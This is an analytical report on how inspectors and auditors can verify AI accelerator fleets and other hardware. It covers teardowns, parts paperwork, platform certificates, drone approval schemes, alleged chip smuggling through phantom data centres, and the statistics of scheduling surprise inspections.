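
Taking apart one 910B was enough to prove that TSMC's silicon had reached Huawei, but not that TSMC had made every 910B. SemiAnalysis wrote in April 2025, in a passage quoted by TechPowerUp, that every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired contained TSMC dies. But it attributed only "the vast majority" of all 910B and 910C chips to TSMC. That caution was sensible because SMIC could make chips of the same class, and the acquired units were whichever ones the buyers could get.

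The results of a teardown apply to the whole fleet only to the extent that the examiners chose units at random and the fleet is uniform. If all the units are identical, examining one is enough, but an inspector who suspects tampering can't assume they are. In a mixed fleet, even a random sample can miss a rare fault.

Some parts of a fleet are more uniform than others. A factory prints the dies of one design from the same set of masks, which work like stencils, so a change to the masks appears on every die printed from them. Imaging one die therefore reveals a lot about the others from that set. Boards can differ individually, because someone can solder an extra component onto just one of them. If the invented operator picks ten of its 10,000 accelerators for a laboratory to examine, the findings about die design apply to any dies made from the same masks. They do not show that the other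 9,990 boards are free of tampering, or even that those boards contain the same dies.

Super Micro faced this problem in 2018, years before the alleged smuggling. According to the hardware security firm River Loop Security (2018), Bloomberg Businessweek claimed on 4 October of that year that Chinese spies had placed components the size of a grain of rice on the company's motherboards. The supposed targets included Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied the claim, and Super Micro hired an outside firm to examine its boards.

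In a letter to customers that December, Super Micro (2018) said the firm had tested "a representative sample" and found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware". The sample included the type of board shown in the article, boards bought by companies named there, and more recent boards. Menn (2018), in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*, cited a source familiar with the work who identified the firm as Nardello & Co. The source said Nardello also examined software and design files, and that customers could ask it for more detail.

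The letter did not say how many boards Nardello tested or how it chose them, so readers could not judge whether the sample was representative. It is also unclear whether the firm examined boards that had been in use at Apple and Amazon. The letter refers to boards "purchased by" companies in the article, while Menn's source refers to versions that were sold to the two companies, which could mean unused boards of the same model. This matters because spies targeting particular customers would have had no reason to alter boards bound for anyone else. In that case, a clean board from the warehouse would be very weak evidence about the boards in Apple's data centres.

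Bloomberg stood by its story after the review, according to SecurityWeek. Most public criticism was of Bloomberg, not of Nardello's methods. Fortune (2018) noted the article's heavy reliance on anonymous sources and doubts about whether such an implant was technically plausible, and reported that no news outlet or security researcher had independently confirmed the claims. These are better reasons to doubt the implants than Nardello's review, which tested a sample of unknown size.

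A manufacturer can make a teardown more convincing by giving up control over which units are examined. DJI, the Chinese drone maker, authorised the US firm OnDefend to take apart and security-test its drones between October 2025 and March 2026. OnDefend bought the consumer drones in shops without telling DJI and took the business models from dealers' existing stock. It found no sign of hardware tampering. DJI is very unlikely to have prepared those units for the test, but a drone altered for a specific customer would not have been on sale in a shop. DJI also said in its announcement that the findings apply only to the hardware, firmware and software versions tested, "as with any point-in-time assessment".

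Investigators in Ukraine who take apart the wreckage of Russian weapons have repeatedly found the Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia AI computer for robots and cameras. In August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) reported one in a new cruise missile and said only that it "may indicate" the use of AI. The module's production date was the tenth week of 2025, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), so Russia must have installed it after that. The date doesn't show how the module got to Russia. Nvidia responded that many resellers offer used Jetsons, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*.

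Investigators learned far more from the Molniya drones that Russia tested over Zaporizhzhia between May and July 2026, because the Jetson module they examined was not encrypted. They could read its software and the terrain images stored on it. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports that the system had learned to recognise petrol-station equipment and could choose its final target without an operator. As DroneXL points out, readable code shows what the hardware was doing, while a chip on a board proves only that the hardware was there. If Russia had encrypted the module, investigators would have learned little more than its part number from the teardown.

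These drones were deployed in the field, but they are not a random sample. Investigators get only the ones that come down where Ukrainians can reach them and that leave recognisable parts. The Zaporizhzhia drones also belonged to a test programme, so the share of them that carried a Jetson is weak evidence of how many Molniyas carry one elsewhere.

Ukraine's public database of recovered parts held 6,377 component records on 13 November 2026, nine of them for Nvidia, according to *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026). The records list which parts investigators have found in which kinds of weapon, and one record may stand for a single wreck or for hundreds of drones in service. Nvidia's 0.14 per cent share of the records is therefore not an estimate of the share of Russian weapons that contain an Nvidia computer.

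## What can records of where parts came from show?

A component-sourcing review checks the sales and shipping records that show who made, sold and supplied each part. Such records might have shown who sold the Jetson module in Russia's missile, which its production date did not. A reviewer can work from a desk, without stopping a server or destroying a chip, and can cover years of past deliveries. But the reviewer sees only documents, so someone still has to establish that they describe the parts in the machine.

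### Following a part through the paperwork

The reviewer usually starts with the bill of materials, which lists every part in a product. An indentured bill of materials is nested, so a server's entry breaks down into boards, and each board into parts such as chips and connectors. The reviewer then collects the other records for the parts that matter to the client.

| Record | Who writes it | What it covers |
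|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | The product's maker | The parts that the design calls for |
| Certificate of origin | The exporter or producer, sometimes with a chamber of commerce's stamp | The country where the part legally counts as made |
| Purchase order and invoice | The buyer and the seller | What they agreed to trade, how many and at what price |
| Bill of lading or air waybill | The carrier or its agent | The goods as the sender described them, and their route |
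| Receiving report | The warehouse or data centre | What staff recorded on arrival |

A certificate of origin is easy to misread because US customs rules generally assign a product to the country where it last underwent a substantial transformation. A board made with one country's chips may therefore count as a product of the country where it was assembled. A buyer who wants to avoid one country's chips needs to know the origin of each chip.

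Avellar and Grunewald describe a documentation check for AI chips, in which an auditor takes a random sample of exported chips and traces each one from the manufacturer to the final facility. The auditor first compares the export licence with the purchase order, the invoice and the buyer's statement of who will use the chips and for what, to check that the parties, quantities and destinations match. The auditor then compares the licence application with the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading or air waybill, and the warehouse's receiving reports and inventory logs.

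Suppose the hypothetical operator's licence, invoice and air waybill all list 100 servers for site C, but the receiving report lists 96. Either four servers containing 32 accelerators disappeared on the way, or a clerk miscounted. The auditor can ask the carrier for its own delivery record, which neither the exporter nor the operator wrote.

Few shipping documents identify individual chips. An air waybill typically gives the number of packages and their weight, so an auditor who starts with one serial number may find only a shipment that probably contained that chip. It helps if the manufacturer recorded which serial numbers went into which crate.

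As with a count in a server hall, what the auditor can find depends on the direction of the trace. An auditor who takes serial numbers from the manufacturer's sales ledger and traces them forward can find chips that never reached the declared site. Starting with the serial numbers in the operator's racks and tracing them back to the seller may reveal purchases from an unauthorised source.

### Forged papers and resale

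Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of documentation checks as low, below both video and on-site inspection. People can forge documents, and companies can hide information behind obscure corporate structures. On their own, the checks would probably work only against actors of low to moderate sophistication.

Resale makes the final holder hard to find. Customers buy directly from Nvidia, from server builders such as Dell, or through distributors, who usually sell to resellers. Only a few distributors are major, but many small resellers operate around the world, and Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow every chip through all of them. US export law still applies to a chip that a foreign reseller owns, but auditors may need a foreign government's cooperation to see the reseller's books.

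Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the chips. When there are warning signs, an exporter must ask questions and may not deliberately avoid the answers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore give documentation checks the modest purpose of confirming that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

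The alleged Super Micro scheme would have been hard to detect from such records. Company-1 did order the servers, so many of the sale documents could have been genuine even though the stated use was false. An auditor who stopped at that sale would have missed the alleged repacking for China. Similarly, TSMC's order records led to Sophgo but did not show how the dies reached Huawei.

Documentation checks are still useful as a first screen. BIS already has the authority to review these records, although it is unclear how systematically it does so. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that language models could do much of the comparison. A forger would also have to make several documents consistent with each other and with the carrier's tracking data. Avellar and Grunewald would combine the checks with research into who owns each customer, to find buyers hiding behind other companies.

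### Designed, bought and installed

A bill of materials is evidence of which parts the design calls for, and a purchase order is evidence of which parts the maker bought. Even if both records are genuine, somebody has to examine the unit to know which parts are in it now.

Suppose each of the operator's 1,250 servers is designed to have one network card from supplier X. The factory runs short and installs equivalent cards from supplier Y in 200 of them. The bill of materials still lists X unless someone updates it. The purchase orders show 1,050 cards from X and 200 from Y, but not which servers contain which. Over the next two years, technicians replace 30 failed cards with whatever spares are available, and neither record changes. A reviewer who reads only the bill of materials would report 1,250 cards from X.

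A dishonest maker can also buy 1,250 approved cards, resell them and install cheaper ones, and the purchase orders would still look correct.

A manufacturer may know little about its suppliers' own suppliers. According to DroneXL (2026), Adam Bry, chief executive of the American drone maker Skydio, conceded in June 2026 that Chinese content in the company's aircraft is effectively untraceable beyond the first tier of suppliers. A month later, the White House executive order *Securing America’s Defense Supply Chains* (2026) called for rules requiring defence contractors to submit a complete indentured bill of materials tracing every part back to its raw materials.

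Most of the order's broader requirements for contractors did not take effect immediately, because the department first has to write them into policies, regulations and contracts (Sopcisak, Leibham and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Defense Supply Chains, Critical Materials*). If Bry is right about the lower tiers, contractors will struggle to complete such a list from their own knowledge. Many would have to pass on their suppliers' assurances, which an auditor would need to check separately.

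### A signed parts list for each machine

Some computer makers provide and digitally sign a platform certificate, which lists the parts that a particular machine contained when it left the factory. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (2022), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, demonstrates how buyers of laptops and servers can use such information to check that the components inside are genuine. The vendor stores the information in the device, and the buyer validates it with commercial and open-source tools.

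The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, publishes the specification for these certificates and last updated it in January 2026. A certificate identifies the machine by a root of trust, such as a security chip that holds a secret key. It can also list the machine's components, with details such as the manufacturer, model and serial number of each. A buyer who receives a server with a certificate would typically compare the two as follows:

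1. Check the signature with the maker's public key, to confirm that nobody has altered the certificate since the maker signed it.
2. Have the server's security chip prove that it holds the key identified in the certificate, to confirm that the certificate belongs to this server.
3. Run a program that collects the identity each installed component reports.
4. Compare the program's results with the certificate, line by line, and look into any part that is missing, extra or different.

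The issuer can record how it collected each component's details, which helps the buyer's program match them.

This comparison comes much closer than a purchase order to showing that a part is in the unit now, but it depends on what the components report. A resistor or a small implant soldered to a board may report nothing, so the program would not detect it. A counterfeit card could pass by reporting the genuine card's serial number, unless the buyer's tools also require a signed reply that only the genuine card can produce.

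Machines also change legitimately after they leave the factory. Under the Trusted Computing Group's specification, a reseller, system integrator or other party can record a change in a Delta Platform Certificate. Suppose a technician at site B replaces a failed accelerator in May. If the technician's employer issues a delta certificate with the new serial number, a comparison in June will match. Otherwise, the comparison will show one accelerator that isn't on the list, and the inspector will have to find out whether this was a repair or a diversion. At the failure rate used earlier, the operator would need about 45 of these certificates a year for accelerators alone.

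Any entity can issue a platform certificate, so whoever checks it has to decide which issuers to trust. An operator that can sign its own delta certificates could replace an approved accelerator with an unapproved one and sign a valid certificate for the change. An export inspector might therefore accept delta certificates only from the manufacturer or an approved repair firm.

NIST's definition of integrity requires that a device be genuine and that someone approved and expected every change to it, according to a passage of the guide quoted by Eclypsium, a security firm that took part in the NIST project. A parts comparison can detect a change, but only a record of who approved the change can show that it was authorised.

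### How a drone gets onto the Blue List

The US Defense Department (also called the Department of War) runs an approval scheme that checks parts lists against real hardware. Its Blue List, which grew out of the Blue UAS (unmanned aircraft system) programme, names the drones and components that military units may buy and operate. In June 2026 the list contained 67 complete drones, and a related catalogue covered 135 companies that sell parts, according to War on the Rocks' *At a Glance* (2026). Nvidia and Qualcomm make the chips in most of the onboard computers.

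Congress has banned the department from buying certain Chinese drones and parts through annual defence laws, the National Defense Authorization Acts (NDAA). DroneXL's *Blue UAS Cleared List* (2026) explains that Congress did not create an agency to certify compliance. "NDAA-compliant" on a product is therefore only the maker's claim, while the Blue List adds an outside check.

The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) took over the list in December 2025. A maker can apply by submitting documents through the agency's portal and hiring a Recognized Assessor, a firm that examines the company and its product and sends in a report, according to *DCMA accelerates Blue List process* (Kaneshiro, 2026). Because the maker hires the assessor, the assessor faces the same commercial pressure as the export auditors in Grunewald's proposal. The Defense Innovation Unit, which designed the assessor programme,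 required assessors to be free of conflicts of interest and left the final decision to the government, according to Autonomy Global's *DIU Blue UAS Recognized Assessors*.

Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Drone Dominance Supply Chain* describes the three parts of the examination. A defence security agency reviews who owns and controls the maker. One of six assessors takes the drone apart and compares its components with the bill of materials. A cyber assessment covers passwords, configuration management and firmware, and finds an average of about ten vulnerabilities per drone.

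The teardowns have revealed counterfeit parts, Chinese components, and chips of unknown origin whose markings or data had been wiped. The makers presumably knew an assessor would open their drones, so bills of materials that nobody checks against the hardware are probably even less reliable.

The assessors and the government help makers replace prohibited parts rather than end their applications, the DCMA commander in charge of the programme says in Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Blue UAS Shift*. According to DCMA, Titan Dynamics, a company that 3D-prints drones, redesigned, rebuilt and resubmitted its drone on the same day it received comments on a few non-compliant parts. That speed helps makers comply, but it also means that a drone can differ from its approved configuration within a day.

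Approval covers only the parts that the rules name. DefenseScoop, as quoted by DroneXL, reported in November 2025 that most of the cleared drones had motors from China, because the original framework did not class parts without computers as critical. War on the Rocks wrote in June 2026 that this loophole had just closed, but the parts schedule it linked to belongs to a separate purchasing programme, Drone Dominance. DCMA intends to base the Blue List on that schedule eventually, but until it does, a drone can be on the list and still fail the schedule's stricter rules.

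### When the maker changes a part

Clearance applies only to a particular configuration of a drone, according to DroneXL's guide to the list. If someone adds another company's radio, swaps the payload or loads different firmware, the listing does not cover the drone until the change has been assessed. The guide cites no regulation for this. Kaneshiro's account explains how a maker joins the list but not how it reports later changes, and neither source gives a deadline for reporting a new part.

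A drone that no longer matches its listing loses the benefits of being listed. Listed drones have standing permission to operate across the department, and many federal and state grants require or favour them. A maker that knowingly misrepresents its parts to win a federal contract may also be liable under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses plus penalties. These consequences depend on somebody noticing the change, since a drone with a different radio can look the same and the model stays on the list.

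The department has planned two kinds of follow-up. Under a July 2025 memo, the list would become a "trust-but-verify system" in which DCMA uses sampling to ensure that vendors meet the legal requirements (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Defense Innovation Unit also said every listed drone would need recurring reassessments. Either could catch a changed part, provided the examiners take apart recently delivered drones rather than one the maker has prepared.

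In the second phase of Drone Dominance, a $1.1 billion programme to buy cheap attack drones, vendors first bring drones to a qualifying event. Successful vendors then deliver 120 drones for a final trial, and the winners receive orders for at least 4,000. S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026) states that vendors are "allowed and encouraged to improve their systems" between the qualifier and the trial. Allowing changes makes sense for a weapon that must be adapted during a war, but it means that a parts check at the qualifier may not describe the drones that soldiers receive.

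Shortages create another reason to substitute parts. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that by late August 2026, the eleven companies that won orders in the programme's first phase had delivered 13,440 of 22,320 drones, and only three had finished. Roblin suggests the likely cause is a lack of NDAA-compliant motors, batteries, chips and other parts. All the drones delivered by three of the companies were still marked "Pending inspection". Roblin notes that this could mean component problems or just bureaucratic delay, so it is not evidence of substitution.

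No public report appears to document a Blue List drone that was delivered with different parts from the approved version. The lack of reports is weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because an outsider would need to take apart a delivered drone and compare it with the approved parts list to detect a swap.

The Royal Navy had a related problem with its K3 Scouts, uncrewed boats built by the British company Kraken. Cameras on the boats contained Chinese-made components that sent automatic status signals to an internet address in China, according to DroneXL's summary of a report in The Telegraph. A routine cyber vulnerability assessment detected the signals after the boats entered service. The Ministry of Defence cut the cameras off from the internet and said it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed its data or systems.

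Kraken said the cameras were NDAA-compliant and that it had known they contained a few foreign components. If so, the cameras may have matched their paperwork exactly. NDAA compliance rules out equipment from the Chinese manufacturers that US law names, but a compliant camera can still contain other Chinese parts.

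## Why can an inspection not show what was installed earlier or later?

Suppose the inspectors at site A do everything right on 3 March. They count 500 servers, and all 160 accelerators in their random sample pass every check. They now know a good deal about what was at the site that day, but much less about whether the same servers were there in February or will be there in April. Inspecting more carefully would do little to change that.

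### One state, many histories

The argument has three steps:

1. An inspection observes a state, meaning what is in the rooms while the inspectors are there.
2. Different histories can end in the same state.
3. If two histories would both have produced what the inspectors saw, seeing it gives them no reason to prefer one to the other.

At least four histories could explain why 500 servers are in the racks at site A. The servers may all have been there since the autumn. Forty may have spent February in another country and come back on 1 March. The site may have held only 460 until 2 March, when a lorry brought forty more from site B. Or the hardware may never have moved, but an administrator may have restored the approved firmware the night before the visit.

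A more thorough inspection can rule out some of these possibilities. If the inspectors have a list of the serial numbers that belong at each site and check enough servers against it, they will notice the forty servers from site B, but they won't notice the trip abroad, because the same servers came back.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the third step exact. The odds between two histories after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the two histories. Suppose the inspectors think there is a 10 per cent chance that the operator lends out 40 of its 500 servers every winter and always gets them back before a visit. The inspectors would certainly see 500 servers whether or not the operator does this, so the ratio is 1 and the probability is still 10 per cent after the visit.

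The same count of 500 servers is strong evidence that the operator did not sell forty servers outright in January, because it would then have only 460 to show. An inspection rules out every history that does not end in the observed state. This is useful because a smuggler who has sold a server can rarely borrow it back for the inspection.

The second step is the most open to challenge, because two histories seldom end in exactly the same physical state. A server that has been moved may have new scratches or a month missing from its logs. Whether inspectors can detect an earlier move therefore depends on whether it left a trace, whether they can find that trace, and whether the operator could have removed it.

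Inspectors have no such evidence about the future. Nothing about a server on 3 March shows that the operator will remove it on 4 March. Inspectors can look for preparations, such as packing crates or a building lease that ends in April, but an operator may also decide to sell the server after the inspection.

### Traces that narrow the past

| Trace | What it can show | Who controls it | How it can fail |
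|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance tickets | When staff repaired, moved or replaced a unit | The operator; the manufacturer keeps its own record of warranty returns | Staff can backdate a ticket or never write one |
| Device logs | Errors, restarts and sometimes running hours | The operator | Staff can wipe them; new entries may overwrite old ones |
| Power bills | The energy a site used each month | The electricity company | Hard to alter, but too coarse to reveal a few missing servers |
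| Network records | When machines exchanged data, and how much | The operator inside the site, the internet provider outside it | The operator can edit its own; the provider may delete old ones |
| Satellite images | The building, its cooling equipment, lorries at the door | The satellite company | Cloud, gaps between passes, and the roof |

Device logs can reach back years. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) used two and a half years of error data from a system with Nvidia A40, A100 and H100 chips. With data like that, an inspector might see that an accelerator reported errors in January and March but none in February. The gap would not prove that the accelerator had been removed, because a healthy chip can go a long time without an error and the server may have been switched off.

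Running hours are a little more informative. Many storage drives count the hours they have been powered on. If a server is supposed to have run without a break since it was installed, a drive that spent February in a crate will be 28 × 24 = 672 hours short. But if the server spent February running in another country, the drive would still have counted those 672 hours. An operator can also swap a drive in minutes.

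Power bills, like power readings, are most useful for detecting when a lot of hardware is missing. Ordinary changes in workload could hide the absence of forty servers. If the operator removed all 500 servers for February, their share of the bill would fall from as much as 3,360 megawatt-hours to almost nothing. Inspectors should request the bill from the electricity company, because the operator can forge the copy it gives them.

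Satellite images are unlikely to reveal that forty servers of this type were moved, because the servers weigh about five tonnes in total and fit in one lorry, which looks like any other from above. Archived images might still show that a building declared to hold thousands of accelerators had no cooling equipment until a week before the visit. The operator can't alter those images, but a satellite must have passed over at a useful time in clear weather.

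Network records are detailed, but the operator controls most of the detail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) builds on proposals to fix this using equipment on the network, with no change to the chips. One proposal is a "digital perimeter" that commits to a cluster's traffic, which means calculating a short digest of the record and handing it over at once. If someone edits the record later, the digest no longer matches. Inspectors could then be confident that nobody had rewritten February's record since February, provided the equipment was already in place and captured all the traffic. If the operator installed the equipment in February, it would be no use for checking January's traffic.

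Some of the best traces come from records made for purposes unrelated to inspections. In November 2026, Bloomberg linked a restricted Nvidia server rack in a Chinese data centre to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, according to *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026). *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in a Shanghai Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company in Shanghai had pledged the rack, a GB300 NVL72 cabinet of 72 linked chips, as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). Bloomberg made the link by taking the rack's serial number from the loan filing and looking it up in a public warranty database.

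A borrower could in principle submit a filing that pledges a rack it doesn't have, though inventing a serial number that matches a real GB300 rack in someone else's database would be harder. The filing doesn't show how the rack reached Shanghai or whether anyone had inspected it somewhere else first.

### How accountants move a count from one date to another

Financial auditors meet this problem every year. A company's accounts may state its stock on 31 December when the auditor counted it on 10 January. To get from one date to the other, auditors add and subtract the recorded movements:

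- Roll-back: earlier balance = count − arrivals since then + departures since then
- Roll-forward: later balance = count + arrivals since the count − departures since the count

Suppose inspectors count 500 servers at site A on 3 March, and the site's log records 12 arrivals and 7 departures between 31 January and that count. Subtracting the arrivals and adding back the departures gives 500 − 12 + 7 = 495 servers on 31 January. If the log then records 20 arrivals and 15 departures by 30 June, the same method gives 500 + 20 − 15 = 505 servers on that date.

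PCAOB's *AS 2510*, the American standard on auditing inventories, says that auditors who have not satisfied themselves by observing the client's own counts can't establish quantities from accounting records alone. They must "make, or observe, some physical counts" and test the transactions between the count and the date of the accounts. For earlier stocks that no auditor observed, the standard lets them infer quantities from tests of past transactions and records of past counts, provided that they are satisfied about the current stock. The international standard, ISA 501, takes the same approach. Its Australian version, published by the AUASB, requires an auditor who relies on a count from another date to obtain evidence about whether the company properly recorded the changes in between.

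Both standards are old. In late 2025, PCAOB staff were developing a proposal to revise AS 2510, the American standard, which the board had adopted as an interim standard in 2003. As of November 2026, the agenda in PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists no inventory project and confirms that the remaining interim standards are still in effect. The IAASB, the international standard-setter, plans to finalize a revision of ISA 501 in early 2028, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026).

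AS 2510 also mentions gross profit tests, in which the auditor uses sales and the usual profit margin to estimate how much stock was sold. An inspector can make a similar check on a data centre that rents out its chips. One accelerator can supply at most 672 hours of computing in a 28-day February. If the operator billed customers for 2.6 million accelerator-hours at site A that month, it must have used at least 3,870 accelerators. An inspector could ask the customers to confirm the invoices, though their confirmation wouldn't show that the accelerators were at site A.

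These calculations are only as reliable as the movement records. Suppose somebody takes forty servers out of site A on 5 February and brings them back on 1 March without logging either move. The roll-back to 31 January still gives 495, which is correct because the forty servers were there that day. A roll-back to 15 February might give 499 when the true figure was 459. The sums balance in both cases, so they give the auditor no sign of the error.

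A second physical count tests the records. If the inspectors return on 30 June and find 465 servers where the roll-forward predicts 505, forty have left without being recorded at some point since March. Guidance to ISA 501 in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* treats such differences as a possible sign that the company's controls over stock movements are not working, so the inspectors should also trust the rest of the log less. But if forty servers went abroad in April and came back in May, both counts would still match the log. To rule that out, somebody has to watch the servers between counts, using seals, cameras or their own presence. Nuclear inspectors call this maintaining continuity of knowledge, and they have lost that continuity in Iran.

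Not knowing what was present on other dates is less of a problem for accountants than for export inspectors, because a balance sheet describes one date, and goods that left the warehouse and came back are still the company's property. An export licence may be breached on every day the servers are away.

### Honest fleets change too

At the replacement rate given earlier, about 0.45 per cent a year, technicians will replace about 18 of site A's 4,000 accelerators in a year. If the inspectors open the same 20 servers a year later, the chance that at least one of the 160 serial numbers has changed is 1 − 0.9955^160, or about 51 per cent, so a changed serial number is very weak evidence of wrongdoing.

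Ordinary turnover also makes cheating easier to hide. An employee could remove a working accelerator, record it as failed and sell it. About 45 failures are expected each year across the four sites, and the total typically varies by about seven in either direction by chance, so ten false failures would not stand out. The expected number is also uncertain, because the rate comes from the 1,056 chips that Cui and colleagues studied, where it means fewer than five replacements a year. Another data centre with hotter rooms or older chips might easily have twice as many failures.

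Inspectors can check the tickets by asking where the failed accelerators went. If the manufacturer received 45 of them under warranty, with serial numbers that match the tickets, the tickets are probably genuine. If the operator says a recycler shredded them, the inspectors need the recycler's records and a reason to trust them.

The 0.45 per cent covers only replacements for hardware and memory faults. Operators also move servers between sites and retire old ones to make room. Each of these changes needs an entry in the log, or a later roll-forward will show a discrepancy even if nobody has stolen anything.

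### The alleged phantom data centres

In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek was developing its next major AI model on several thousand Nvidia Blackwell chips. The United States does not allow the export of these chips to China. Six unnamed people with knowledge of the matter said that smugglers sent servers to data centres in countries that are allowed to buy them, took the servers apart there and brought the pieces into China.

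An inspection allegedly took place in the middle of this sequence. The servers left for China after passing inspection by companies that develop server equipment, according to Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). In the fuller account in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*, shell companies bought enough servers for a data centre and installed them to specification in Southeast Asia. Contractors for Nvidia's server-building partners confirmed the installation and its compliance with export rules. The smugglers then dismantled the racks one by one and carried the parts over the border in suitcases. They preferred eight-chip servers to 72-chip racks, which are much harder to move discreetly.

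The accounts differ on who did the checking. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* reports that Nvidia or its partners installed and tested the chips. Engineers test a new installation mainly to see whether it works, so this may have been a much weaker check on diversion than "inspection" suggests. All three articles retell the same report, so their agreement on the other details does not confirm those details.

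If the story is true, the inspectors may not have made any mistake. The replicas in the Super Micro case would have failed when switched on, but these servers were genuine, working and at the declared address on the day of the inspection. An accelerator that signed a reply to the inspectors' random number would have passed legitimately.

Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had not "seen any substantiation or received tips" about phantom data centres built to deceive it and its partners. It called such smuggling "far-fetched" and said it pursues any tip. The absence of tips is not very reassuring, because a contractor who signs off an installation and leaves would not be there to notice if the hardware were removed a month later.

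In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official went further, saying in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, which were probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. The statement therefore supports the claim that DeepSeek ended up with Blackwell chips, but it does not show that the chips had ever been in a data centre in Southeast Asia or that anybody had inspected them there.

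The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips, but at least one survived. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which Will DePue published in November 2026, is a forensic analysis of the models' weights, the large sets of numbers that make up a trained network. Before training, a developer fills a new network with random-looking starting values, and their pattern depends partly on the chip that generates them. DePue recovered traces of these values from the companies' published weights, then searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce them.

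Two DeepSeek models released in April 2026 matched Blackwell chips, as did four models from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. For the six Blackwell matches, the strongest evidence ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above random variation, compared with about 8 for the best match expected by chance in a search that large. DePue estimates that one of DeepSeek's two training runs needed roughly 1,000 to 1,500 chips and the other 2,000 to 2,500. That fits the "several thousand" in The Information's report, assuming the chips that generated the starting values also did the training.

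This is good evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips. The analysis includes the caveat that it does not establish where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access or whether anyone broke export rules. The same weights could have come from chips smuggled out of an inspected data centre, chips diverted before anyone installed them, or chips that never entered China. Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries, and *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that BIS was reviewing the practice in August 2026. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that US officials also worried that Chinese firms had bought Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries. The official's remark about Inner Mongolia would rule out the options outside China, but the government has published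 nothing to support it.

The larger DeepSeek model matched the GB200 or GB300, the versions of Blackwell that Nvidia sells mainly in 72-chip racks. This fits poorly with the suitcase route, because The Information's sources said that smugglers preferred the smaller servers. Perhaps DeepSeek had more than one source of chips. The rack in the Shanghai loan filing suggests that large systems do reach China somehow.

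Nvidia has since shifted its position on smuggling in general. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) adds that no company can stop smuggling alone and that he believes Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them. The testimony does not mention phantom data centres, for which the evidence is still the accounts of six unnamed people in one report. Electricity bills from the sites in Southeast Asia would be a good way to test those accounts, since a hall emptied after the inspection would have stopped using power.

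### Choosing the day, and keeping it secret

An inspection can detect a temporary absence of hardware only if it takes place during that absence. Suppose forty servers are away from site A for 30 days in a year, and the inspectors come once, on a day that the operator can't predict. The probability that they arrive during the absence is 30/365, or about 8 per cent. They would then also have to notice that the servers were missing, which depends on how many units they check.

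More visits raise the chance of catching an absence, but slowly. If an absence lasts *d* days and inspectors make *n* visits on independent random days in a year, the probability that at least one visit falls within the absence is 1 − (1 − *d*/365)^*n*. For a 30-day absence and twelve visits, the probability is 1 − (335/365)^12, or about 64 per cent.

| Length of absence | 1 visit a year | 4 visits | 12 visits |
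|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2% | 7% | 21% |
| 30 days | 8% | 29% | 64% |
| 90 days | 25% | 68% | 97% |

Inspectors would need 35 visits a year to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a 30-day absence, so a clean result is weak evidence. If they initially see a 10 per cent chance that such an absence is happening, they should lower that estimate only to 9.3 per cent after one clean surprise visit, and to 3.8 per cent after twelve.

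Spreading the twelve visits out, with one on a random day of each month, is better against an operator that fixes its dates in advance. If every month has 30 days, a 30-day absence then coincides with a visit at least 75 per cent of the time. But an operator can instead wait for a visit before it acts. If the inspectors come on the 2nd of the month, the operator knows that nobody will return until the next month begins. It can send the servers away on the 3rd and have them back 30 days later, with only a 2 in 30, or 7 per cent, risk of a visit while they are gone.

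A daily lottery avoids this. If each day carries the same 12 in 365 chance of a visit, whatever happened the day before, a 30-day absence will overlap with at least one visit about 63 per cent of the time, no matter when it starts. However, some sites will get two visits in a week and then none for months, which can look careless to anyone who doesn't know how the inspectors chose the dates.

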